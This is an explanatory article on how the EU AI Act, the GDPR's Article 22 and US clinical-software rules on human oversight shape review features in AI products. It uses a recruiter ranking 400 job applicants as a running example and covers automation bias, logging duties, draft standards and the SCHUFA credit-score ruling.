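# How legal human-oversight requirements shape review features in AI products

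## Which laws require a person to review what an AI system produces?

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to rank job applicants, score borrowers, flag medical scans and sort benefit claims. Some laws require a person to take part, and others treat an organisation more lightly if a person does. Both kinds of rule are *human-oversight mandates*. The three that matter most here are Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's data protection law), and a condition in US medical-device law for software that advises clinicians. These rules have an effect only if someone builds a screen where a person can inspect, question, approve, change or stop what the system produces. Companies that sell AI products build such *review features* partly because of these laws. It is still unclear how often the features change a bad decision and how often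 they only record that someone looked.

A recruiter might have 400 applications for one vacancy. The employer has bought a tool that scores and ranks them. The recruiter reads the top 20, picks six for interview, and presses a button that sends a rejection to the 380 applicants ranked lower. Reading those 380 applications at three minutes each would have taken 19 hours.

Under the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, this recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its scores, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard or reverse them, and stop the tool. Under the GDPR, it matters more whether any person took a real part in rejecting the 380 applicants. If nobody did, an applicant may be able to demand that a person review the decision.

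### Review that could change the result

In a *substantive review*, the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result, and does so when the output is wrong. A *formal review* is a step that someone carries out and records but that would not change a wrong output. The recruiter's reading of the top 20 may well be substantive, but the button is formal review at best. If the tool ranked a strong applicant 212th because it could not parse a foreign qualification, that applicant would still be rejected, however good the recruiter is.

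The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a procedural formality, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible good effect on outcomes. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so these are working definitions that no court has to follow.

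Even expert reviewers can be ineffective if they lack the power to change how a system is used. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

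A reviewer with full authority may also fail to use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone doesn't show automation bias, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Stronger evidence would be how often they followed the tool when its score was wrong.

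### A duty to design for oversight

Article 14 requires *high-risk systems* to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those that are a safety part of a regulated product. The duty falls mainly on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer in the example is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, but either way it must identify them before the product goes on sale.

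Having a person make the final decision does not exempt a vendor from the rules for high-risk AI systems. In 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, human involvement does not affect the classification because it cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which it operates, yet the rules require it for high-risk systems. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that for employers, a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a human makes the final one.

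The Act exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, or that only improve something a person has already finished. The type and degree of human involvement can help a company show that its tool qualifies, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing for employers. But a listed system that profiles people cannot use these exemptions, according to another firm, Slaughter and May. Profiling is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and it is hard to see how a tool could score 400 applicants without doing it.

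Under this law, the vendor of the ranking tool has to equip the recruiter to understand a score and overrule it. An "approve" button alone doesn't help the vendor comply, because the design duty is meant to reward vendors for making reviewers capable of oversight.

 is about as firm as a lawyer's advice can be, for now, on which designs will pass. A system that conforms to the official technical standards will enjoy a presumption of compliance, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The missing standards are one reason why lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which will not reach hiring tools until December 2027. A cost-conscious provider will look for the cheapest design that passes here too, so a great deal hangs on how demanding those standards turn out to be. And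 outside biometric identification, Article 14 requires only that people *can* override the system. A product can comply with a stop button that nobody ever presses.

### Human involvement as a way out

Other laws apply stricter rules to organisations only when humans are not involved enough. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators read this as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The GDPR's preamble, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

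An employer can try to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22 or make sure that the decision isn't solely automated. A guest post on an LSE blog (2023) described keeping a human in the loop as the simplest way for recruiters to comply. This is sound legal advice. However, the employer gets the full legal benefit as soon as the human involvement is enough to count, and every further hour of reading costs money without adding to that benefit. An employer with nineteen hours of files to review therefore wants the least involvement that counts. Article 22 binds the employer, as the organisation that controls the data, and affects the vendor through what its customers want to buy.

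In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued draft guidelines on automated decision-making. Under them, human oversight had to be more than a "token gesture" and had to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* reported. A company could not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles, according to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*. The UK has since put this idea into statute. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*.

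A stricter test for human involvement usefully raises the minimum standard of review, but there is still no reward for exceeding it. It also gives employers good reason to buy products that log every file a recruiter opens and every click, since they may have to prove the recruiter's involvement two years later. That log is useful as evidence whether or not the recruiter was paying attention.

In the United States, the legal test applies to the software itself. *Clinical decision support* is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on which products qualify. Software must meet four conditions to be excluded, including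 *Criterion 4*, which requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation.

Criterion 4 resembles a design duty because it gives vendors a direct reason to put explanations and sources on the screen. But it is a threshold for exemption from device regulation, so a vendor who has shown enough to qualify has no legal reason under this rule to show more. The exemption also doesn't depend on whether a particular doctor reads the explanation. Among the elements of substantive review, Criterion 4 bears most directly on information.

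### A right to a person afterwards

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception to make a decision by machine alone must afterwards let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains these rights to the public.

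A vendor whose customers must honour this right has reason to build a channel for complaints, a view of the whole case, and a way to reverse the result, rather than an approval button. Unlike the recruiter, the reviewer can learn from the applicant what the tool missed. Hunton Andrews Kurth noted that the 2017 draft guidelines called for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. Careful review also takes little time at this stage. If four of the 380 rejected applicants complain and each case takes half an hour, the employer spends two hours. The other 376 get no review, and some may not realise a machine rejected them.

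The right to human intervention under Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, so an employer that involves a person enough in the initial decision does not have to reconsider it under that article. If a regulator accepts a review that is only a formality as enough involvement, an applicant can be rejected without anyone having really considered the application or having to reconsider it.

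A pending reform could change which route employers choose. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), could allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken it. That would make the contract exception easier to use, and some employers might then drop the nominal reviewer, automate openly and rely on review after a complaint. The change is not law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and that talks cannot start until the Parliament settles its own.

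| Regime | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What it requires | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (design duty) | Providers of high-risk systems, with some measures left to deployers | A high-risk use, even if a person makes the final decision | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | No. It applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products |
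| GDPR, Article 22 (threshold and right) | The organisation that controls the personal data, such as the employer | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A valid exception, plus safeguards such as human intervention on request | Yes |
| US Criterion 4 (threshold) | Developers who want their clinical software to stay outside device regulation | Reliance on the exemption | A basis for each recommendation that clinicians can review independently, alongside three other conditions | Yes |

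### Approving each decision, or watching over many

"Human review" can mean that a person approves each output before it takes effect, or that a person monitors the system as it runs and steps in when something looks wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act includes both. Its general provisions on detecting anomalies and on the stop button fit the monitoring role. It is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

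Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about individual people, so monitoring a tool's overall results does not easily satisfy it. If the recruiter never opens the 380 files but watches a dashboard of rejection rates and can halt the tool at any moment, that might be good oversight under the AI Act. But on the natural reading of "solely" in Article 22, the tool still made each rejection without human involvement. A vendor can therefore build an excellent monitoring console and still leave its customers at legal risk under the GDPR.

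The two jobs also go wrong in different ways. Someone who approves cases one at a time sees the system's suggestion first and tends to follow it, especially after hundreds of files. The work grows with the number of cases, so at high volume it becomes either expensive or a formality. Someone who monitors can cover thousands of decisions and may notice a pattern that no single file reveals, such as the tool ranking every applicant with a foreign degree near the bottom. But this person depends on what the system shows them. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to a person, because a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built a way for it to defer. Its example of better design is a benefits system that alerts an official when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. The hiring tool that could not parse a qualification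 gave no alert and produced a low score that looked like any other on the recruiter's screen.

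## What must a high-risk AI system let its overseer do under the EU AI Act?

From December 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act will require companies that put AI tools for ranking job applicants on the EU market to design them so that a person can catch and undo errors in the ranking. For example, a tool might rank an applicant 212th out of 400 after failing to parse a foreign qualification. A recruiter who sees only a ranked list of names can't distinguish that applicant from the weaker ones nearby. Other articles require a manual, a log and a trained person on the employer's side.

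Article 14(1), in the text on the European Commission's site, includes the interface in the design for oversight. Under Article 14(2), oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. In hiring, the remaining risk is mostly discrimination. A tool can meet its accuracy target and still unfairly rank older applicants lower, so the recruiter has to watch for discrimination as well as wrong scores.

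Article 14(2) also covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. A clear example is a recruiter who has one afternoon to review 400 files and treats the ranking as final. A provider would therefore struggle to defend a poor review screen by pointing to a manual that tells recruiters to read every file.

### Built into the product or left to the employer

Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, whether the provider builds them in, leaves them to the deployer, or does some of each. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool worries about mass rejections. It could keep the "reject all" button inactive until the recruiter has opened 20 randomly chosen files from the 380. Or it could add a sentence to the manual advising employers to check a sample. At three minutes a file, either measure asks for an hour of the recruiter's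 time, but the inactive button is much harder to ignore. (The recruiter could still open 20 files in 20 seconds.)

The Act doesn't tell vendors whether to build an oversight measure into the product or to put it in the manual for the employer to carry out. Putting it in the manual is cheaper, doesn't annoy customers, and shifts the work and much of the blame to the employer. The manual has some legal force, because Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. But the product works the same way if they don't, so someone has to check.

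### The five abilities on a recruiter's screen

Article 14(4) lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) helps show what these could mean in a hiring tool, because it turns legal phrases into things a developer could put on a screen. Working with a bank's AI developers and compliance staff, the research team broke Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for developers. Nobody has to answer these questions, and the team has yet to evaluate them in user studies.

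The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies (point a). In the hiring tool, this could be a flag on the 212th file that reads "qualification not recognised", plus a panel showing how applicants with foreign degrees are faring overall. Punzi and colleagues ask developers which anomalies the overseer must be told about, and how. A vendor could instead supply only a PDF of known limitations, including "may not recognise some foreign qualifications". The recruiter would then know that the problem exists, but not which of the 380 files it affects.

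Point (b) requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. This is the easiest ability for a vendor to provide nominally, arguably just by adding a line under the ranking that says "scores may be wrong". The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification. The questions from Punzi and colleagues suggest more demanding designs, such as revealing information in stages or offering several alternative outputs instead of one prediction. In a hiring tool, the recruiter might have to read a file and form a view before the score appears. This deliberately slows the work down, so a customer might choose a competitor's product instead.

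To interpret an output correctly (point c), the recruiter has to know what a difference in score means. Suppose the 20th applicant scored 71.4 and the 21st scored 71.3. The recruiter reads one file and rejects the other unread, although the difference is probably noise. Punzi and colleagues ask how the tool tells users when the difference between candidates' scores isn't statistically significant. A screen could group such candidates into bands. But a vendor that shows only ranks, with a short explanation beside each, could argue that it had supplied an interpretation tool, since the Act doesn't specify which tools to use.

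The explanations may also mislead. If a language model produces the score, it can also produce fluent reasons that have little to do with how it reached that score. Punzi and colleagues ask developers whether they have considered that explanations from a third-party model may be unreliable. A vendor that rents a closed model from another company may have trouble checking this. The model's developer has to give the vendor only a high-level description, while the fuller technical file is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Act leaves the two companies to settle the rest in a written agreement, but the vendor of the hiring tool remains responsible for compliance. The vendor may therefore want to give recruiters a faithful explanation but lack the information to do so.

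Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a given case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter disregards the score by reading the file without it, and overrides it by moving the applicant from 212th place onto the interview list. Reversal is harder, because the rejection email may already have gone out. A 24-hour delay before the tool sends rejections would make reversal much more useful. A vendor might instead provide an "edit status" field several clicks deep in each record. The article doesn't limit the number of clicks, but a recruiter who wanted to correct 30 files that way would probably give up.

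Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar (point e). The use of a stop button is obvious for a machine with moving parts, but for a hiring tool the difficulty is handling unfinished work. If the recruiter stops the tool after it has scored 250 of the 400 applicants, the other 150 must not end up at the bottom of the list with a score of zero. Punzi and colleagues raise the related question of what happens to cases the system has already processed. An on/off switch in the settings menu would leave the recruiter to solve both problems.

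A product that did all five well would give its user most of the information needed for substantive review, and the means to act on it. But the list in Article 14(4) does not include time for review, so it would allow a product with excellent flags and explanations to be used by a recruiter who has 15 seconds for each file.

### Two people for a face match

Only one part of Article 14 requires human review before anyone acts on a system's output. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification. Article 14 does not require even one person to confirm each of the hiring tool's rejections.

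To support this stricter rule, Article 12(3) requires biometric systems to log the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An authority can therefore find out who confirmed a match.

Even so, the rule doesn't guarantee substantive review. The two reviewers must verify the match separately, which should stop one from copying the other. But both see the same suggested match, so the rule does much less to stop them from accepting it uncritically. Their errors could easily coincide, and the second review would then add little.

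### What goes into the manual and the log

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances known to create risks, and the oversight measures under Article 14. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and the kind of input data the system needs. Much of this information could help the job applicant ranked 212th. Punzi and colleagues ask, for example, whether the instructions tell the deployer what to do with a CV from someone outside the groups the provider tested. An employer who knew that the provider had tested the system only on domestic qualifications could have a person review every CV with foreign ones.

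But "where appropriate" lets a vendor decide that a breakdown by group is not appropriate for its product. And someone in procurement may read the manual while the recruiter never sees it.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications of the system, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer. The table applies this to the hiring round. Its middle column describes a thorough log, modelled partly on the questions for recruitment tools, and its right-hand column gives the legal position.

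| Event | Entry in a thorough log | How clearly Article 12 requires it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool scores a CV | Time, model version, input and score | Clear that events need recording, but the level of detail depends on the system's purpose |
| The parser fails on a qualification | The file, the missing field, and whether the recruiter saw an alert | Fairly clear if the failure may create a risk, though the vendor decides what counts as a failure |
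| The vendor replaces the language model | Old and new versions, date, reason, and results of new tests | Clear if the change may be a substantial modification |
| The recruiter moves an applicant up from 212th place | Who did it, when, the old and new positions, and the reason | Not named, though it would help both vendor and employer to monitor the tool |
| The recruiter rejects 380 applicants at once | Who did it, when, and how many of the files they had opened | Not named |
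| The employer suspends the tool | Time of the first warning, time of suspension, and notice to the vendor | Fairly clear, as part of the employer's monitoring |

The Act doesn't name the log entries that reveal most about the recruiter's review. A vendor could record every score and software update but keep no record that one person rejected 380 people in four seconds. It could argue that Article 12 is about the system's behaviour and that the recruiter's behaviour is the employer's business. The counterargument is that a pattern of overrides, or the absence of any, is relevant to whether the system presents a risk. This second reading seems to me to fit the Article's purpose better, but only if oversight is part of how the system works, which a vendor could dispute.

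Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a hiring dispute. If an employer deletes its logs after six months and an applicant complains in the seventh, the best evidence of what the recruiter did may be gone.

### The employer's share

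Under Article 26, the deployer, here the employer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the tool's operation on the basis of the instructions, and suspend use if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. Of the conditions for substantive review, Article 14 mostly covers information, and Article 26(2) covers competence and authority. Time might come under "support", since an employer that gives a recruiter 19 hours of reading to do in one afternoon has arguably not supported them.

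The employer can cite Article 26(3), which leaves it free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per file. Under Article 27, a public authority must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, including how it will implement human oversight. Most private employers using a hiring tool have no such duty.

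Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. This lets job applicants put some pressure on employers, because an employer that has to explain a rejection will at least have to look at the applicant's file.

Article 99 sets the same maximum fine for providers that breach their duties, including Article 14, and for deployers that breach theirs under Article 26. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a vendor with a turnover of €40 million faces at most €1.2 million. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this lower cap to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small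 or medium-sized.

The same law moved some enforcement from national authorities to the EU's AI Office, which supervises a hiring tool if one company makes both the tool and the general-purpose model underneath it. The Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day until the company complies. National authorities still supervise employers who only use the tool.

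### Can anyone prove that a reviewer was unaware?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act is wrong to place the duty on automation bias on the provider, or at least on the provider alone. Psychological research links the bias to the design of the interface and the information on it, which the provider controls. But it also links the bias to tiredness, workload, training, the complexity of the task, the social environment and whether the person is accountable for the outcome. The provider controls few of these. The vendor of the hiring tool can design a careful warning, but it can't change the fact that the recruiter has one afternoon to get through 400 files.

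Article 26 answers part of this, as Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge. It never mentions automation bias, but they think it plausible to read "competence, training and support" in the light of Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of the bias as far as they control its causes. That reading seems right, because it would be strange for the Act to require a product that can make recruiters aware of the bias but let an employer train them without mentioning it. It is still an interpretation, though, and awareness does little for overworked recruiters, who may know that the scores are unreliable and still have no time to read the files.

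The amending law also weakened Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. They now need only take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26(2) still requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems, but an employer might cite the weaker Article 4 when arguing about how much training is enough.

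The other criticism is that a breach would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and the provider has to enable it rather than produce it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider must still consider whether its measures work, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. On their view, the occurrence of automation bias could be evidence of a breach. But one decision will rarely show that the bias occurred. If the recruiter rejected the 212th applicant, the reason may have been over-reliance, haste, or an honest judgement that the person was unsuitable. To identify the reason, an authority would need many decisions or an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only viable method for now. An expert could examine what the recruiter had been told about the bias, or check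 the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention.

It may also be unclear what the right decision was. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, the provider's own fairness standard requires each minority group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool does not meet the standard. A human overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistical thresholds. Without an agreed correct answer, it is hard to show that the overseer deferred to a wrong output.

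These difficulties may make the awareness duty in Article 14(4)(b) close to unenforceable in individual cases, but they are less serious for the staffing duty in Article 26(2), which is fairly routine to inspect. An authority can use rosters, training records and access settings to check whether the employer gave any training, whether a recruiter's account had permission to override a score, and how many files the recruiter had to handle in a day. It doesn't need to know what the recruiter was thinking. How much this helps depends on what authorities accept as "necessary" training and support. The amending law adds Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, so the Commission may eventually clarify this for employers.

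Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that a provider could make overseers too distrustful of the system. To be safe, it might fill the screen with warnings that its scores may be wrong, leading recruiters to overrule good recommendations as well as bad ones. Those errors would harm the employer and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The wording of the standards could then stay the same while the expected measures changed with the evidence.

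### The standard is still a draft

Whether a warning label is enough will depend heavily on the harmonised standards. A system that follows one is presumed to comply only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The relevant project began as one document, prEN 18229-1, which covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Comments on an early version closed in November 2024, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS.

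The draft standard now covers logging, transparency and human oversight in separate parts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft of Part 1 dated May 2026, covers only logging. The European standards bodies sent it to their national members for comment, a stage called enquiry, and it is marked as subject to change without notice. Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. Part 3 covers human oversight. The German standards body released it for comment in August as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a deadline of 7 October.

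The contents list that DIN published for Part 3 suggests that the drafters considered several of the gaps in Article 14. One clause covers the conditions under which a provider may leave measures to the deployer, and another covers limits to the residual risk, so providers may not be free to hand a measure to the deployer through a sentence in the manual. The draft also has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and a clause on overload. For biometric systems, it covers technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications and the independence of the reviewers.

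The standard puts "Testing for automation bias" under its own heading, separate from awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier had suggested that empirical tests of each oversight arrangement might be the gold standard, but expected standards bodies to be reluctant to require them everywhere because of the cost. If the final version of the clause requires a provider to show recruiters wrong scores and count how many they catch, a line of warning text will no longer be enough to obtain the presumption of conformity. If it accepts a written assessment, the warning may still be enough. Deciding what such a test should measure requires distinguishing substantive review from formal review, a problem that arises well beyond this standard.

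A companion document on the technical side of logging is also unfinished. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* entry gives a planned publication date of June 2027, less than six months before the rules reach hiring tools. Vendors designing products today have to guess the standard's requirements, and those that overestimate them will have spent money on review features that weren't required.

### Lighter rules where a person is involved

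Article 14 doesn't apply to some products in the Act's listed areas. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. Three of these cover procedural work, preparatory work and improvements to finished work. The other covers systems that detect patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, provided they aren't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment "without proper human review". The ranking tool doesn't qualify under any of the four because it profiles people.

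A simpler product might be exempt, such as the parser sold on its own, which turns CVs into a uniform table of degrees, dates and job titles. The Act's preamble gives the conversion of unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so the vendor can treat the parser as exempt if it doesn't count as profiling. But the parser is what lost the foreign qualification. The recruiter would now read all 400 rows personally, see a blank in the degree column, and reject the applicant. A person would have made the decision, and the Act wouldn't have required the vendor to provide a flag, a log or a warning.

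The condition on detecting patterns has a similar weakness. Suppose a tool compares a recruiter's finished decisions with their past ones and flags an unusual acceptance, and the recruiter then reverses it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can operate here too, that it is hard to prove the tool had no influence, and that the Act sets no standard for the reviewer's role. The exemption depends on proper human review, yet it frees the provider from having to give the reviewer the five abilities. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to check the safeguards in Article 14(4)(b) before declaring a system exempt. This would partly fix the problem with little extra work, though providers would still be assessing their own systems.

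No authority approves the exemption in advance. The provider documents its own assessment, registers the system in an EU database, and shows the assessment to an authority on request. In 2026 the European Union kept the registration duty but deleted two items from the required entry, including a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. Outsiders can still see which condition the provider relied on, but they can no longer see the provider's reasons.

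Under Article 50(4), an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers text from any AI system, high-risk or not.

Article 50(4) doesn't say how careful a review must be to qualify for the exception. If a local news site publishes 60 AI-written reports of council meetings each day, an editor who spends 30 seconds on each can finish in half an hour, and the site may then claim the exception and drop the label. Thirty seconds is enough to notice a garbled headline but far too little to check a vote count against the minutes. The requirement of editorial responsibility helps, because a publisher that answers for its errors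 has a reason to find them, which the provider of an exempt hiring tool may lack. But dropping the label removes a cue that might have led readers to check for themselves.

### When the rules start, and which systems they miss

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14, which covers human oversight, may never apply in full to some of those products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission is to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules.

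Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once the provider has placed the first unit of that type and model there. A vendor that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to new customers in 2030 without meeting Article 14. The provision covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so those customers would have no staffing duty under Article 26 either. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

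Few tools built on language models are likely to stay unchanged for long, because model developers retire old versions. Punzi and colleagues give replacing the underlying model as an example of what might count as a "substantial modification". This is a different legal term from a "significant change in design", but a new model would plausibly be both. Older and simpler scoring tools could stay unchanged for much longer. Their vendors also have a reason to leave the review screen alone, since a thorough redesign to help recruiters catch errors might itself bring the product under the Act.

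## How much human involvement takes a decision outside the GDPR's limits on automation?

Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions made by machines alone. An employer whose recruiter rejects 380 applicants with one button would like the recruiter's involvement to be enough to avoid those limits. Regulators first looked at what the human reviewer reads and can change. Courts have since also considered how far the machine's output determines the result. The courts' approach matters most to companies that sell scores, because a score may count as an automated decision even if an employee of the customer signs off every case.

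### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A refused loan or rejected job application usually meets the third condition, so organisations tend to argue about whether the decision was "solely" automated. That is also the easiest condition for them to change, by involving a human in the decision.

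An organisation that can't avoid Article 22 needs one of its three exceptions, and each is harder to use than it sounds. Explicit consent is doubtful in lending because, as Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, people who refuse would probably suffer for it, so those who agree haven't agreed freely. Authorisation by law requires an EU or national law that also protects the person's interests.

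The remaining exception, necessity for a contract, is a strict test, although the regulators' own example favours employers. In that example, a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 400 applications could read them all in 20 hours, which is tedious but feasible.

When an automated decision relies on the contract or consent exception, applicants still have the right to ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision afterwards. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU also listed safeguards from the GDPR's preamble that apply before anyone complains, including sound statistical methods and measures against error and discrimination.

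### The regulators' test

The Article 29 Working Party adopted the final version of its guidelines (WP251) in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that May. Like the draft, the final guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies machine-made profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Under WP251, organisations should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

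On this test, the 380 rejections still count as solely automated despite the recruiter's authority and skill, because the recruiter never opened the files. If the employer then had the recruiter open each file for 15 seconds, the review would take 95 minutes and produce 380 log entries. WP251 sets no minimum time, so the employer could argue that the score and a three-line summary were all the relevant data. That argument is weak if the summary left out a foreign qualification, but someone would have to read the full file to discover the omission.

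"Actual influence" is also awkward to apply. A recruiter who reads 50 files carefully and agrees with the tool each time has changed no results, but might well have corrected the tool if it had been wrong.

### A score can be the decision

A lender refused credit to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only did preparatory work and that the lender made the decision.

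The Court of Justice rejected this. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that a person will repay, if the lender draws strongly on that probability when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in nearly all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried that if only the lender had duties under Article 22, OQ could ask the lender for an explanation it probably didn't have, while SCHUFA, which did have one, would have no duty to provide it.

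Under the judgment, a credit score can itself count as the decision. Because nobody at the credit bureau reviews each score before it goes out, that decision is solely automated, even if a loan officer later signs the refusal. The officer can change this only by making the outcome depend less on the score.

The bureau and the lender can therefore be in different legal positions. The table shows how SCHUFA and WP251 apply to four ways of using the same score.

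| How the lender uses the score | Is the score an automated decision by the bureau? | Is the refusal a solely automated decision by the lender? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below a cut-off | Yes | Yes |
| An officer signs each refusal but follows the score almost every time | Yes, on the reasoning in SCHUFA | Probably, if the officer has no actual influence |
| Software combines the score with income, debts and payment history, and no single factor dominates | Probably not | Yes |
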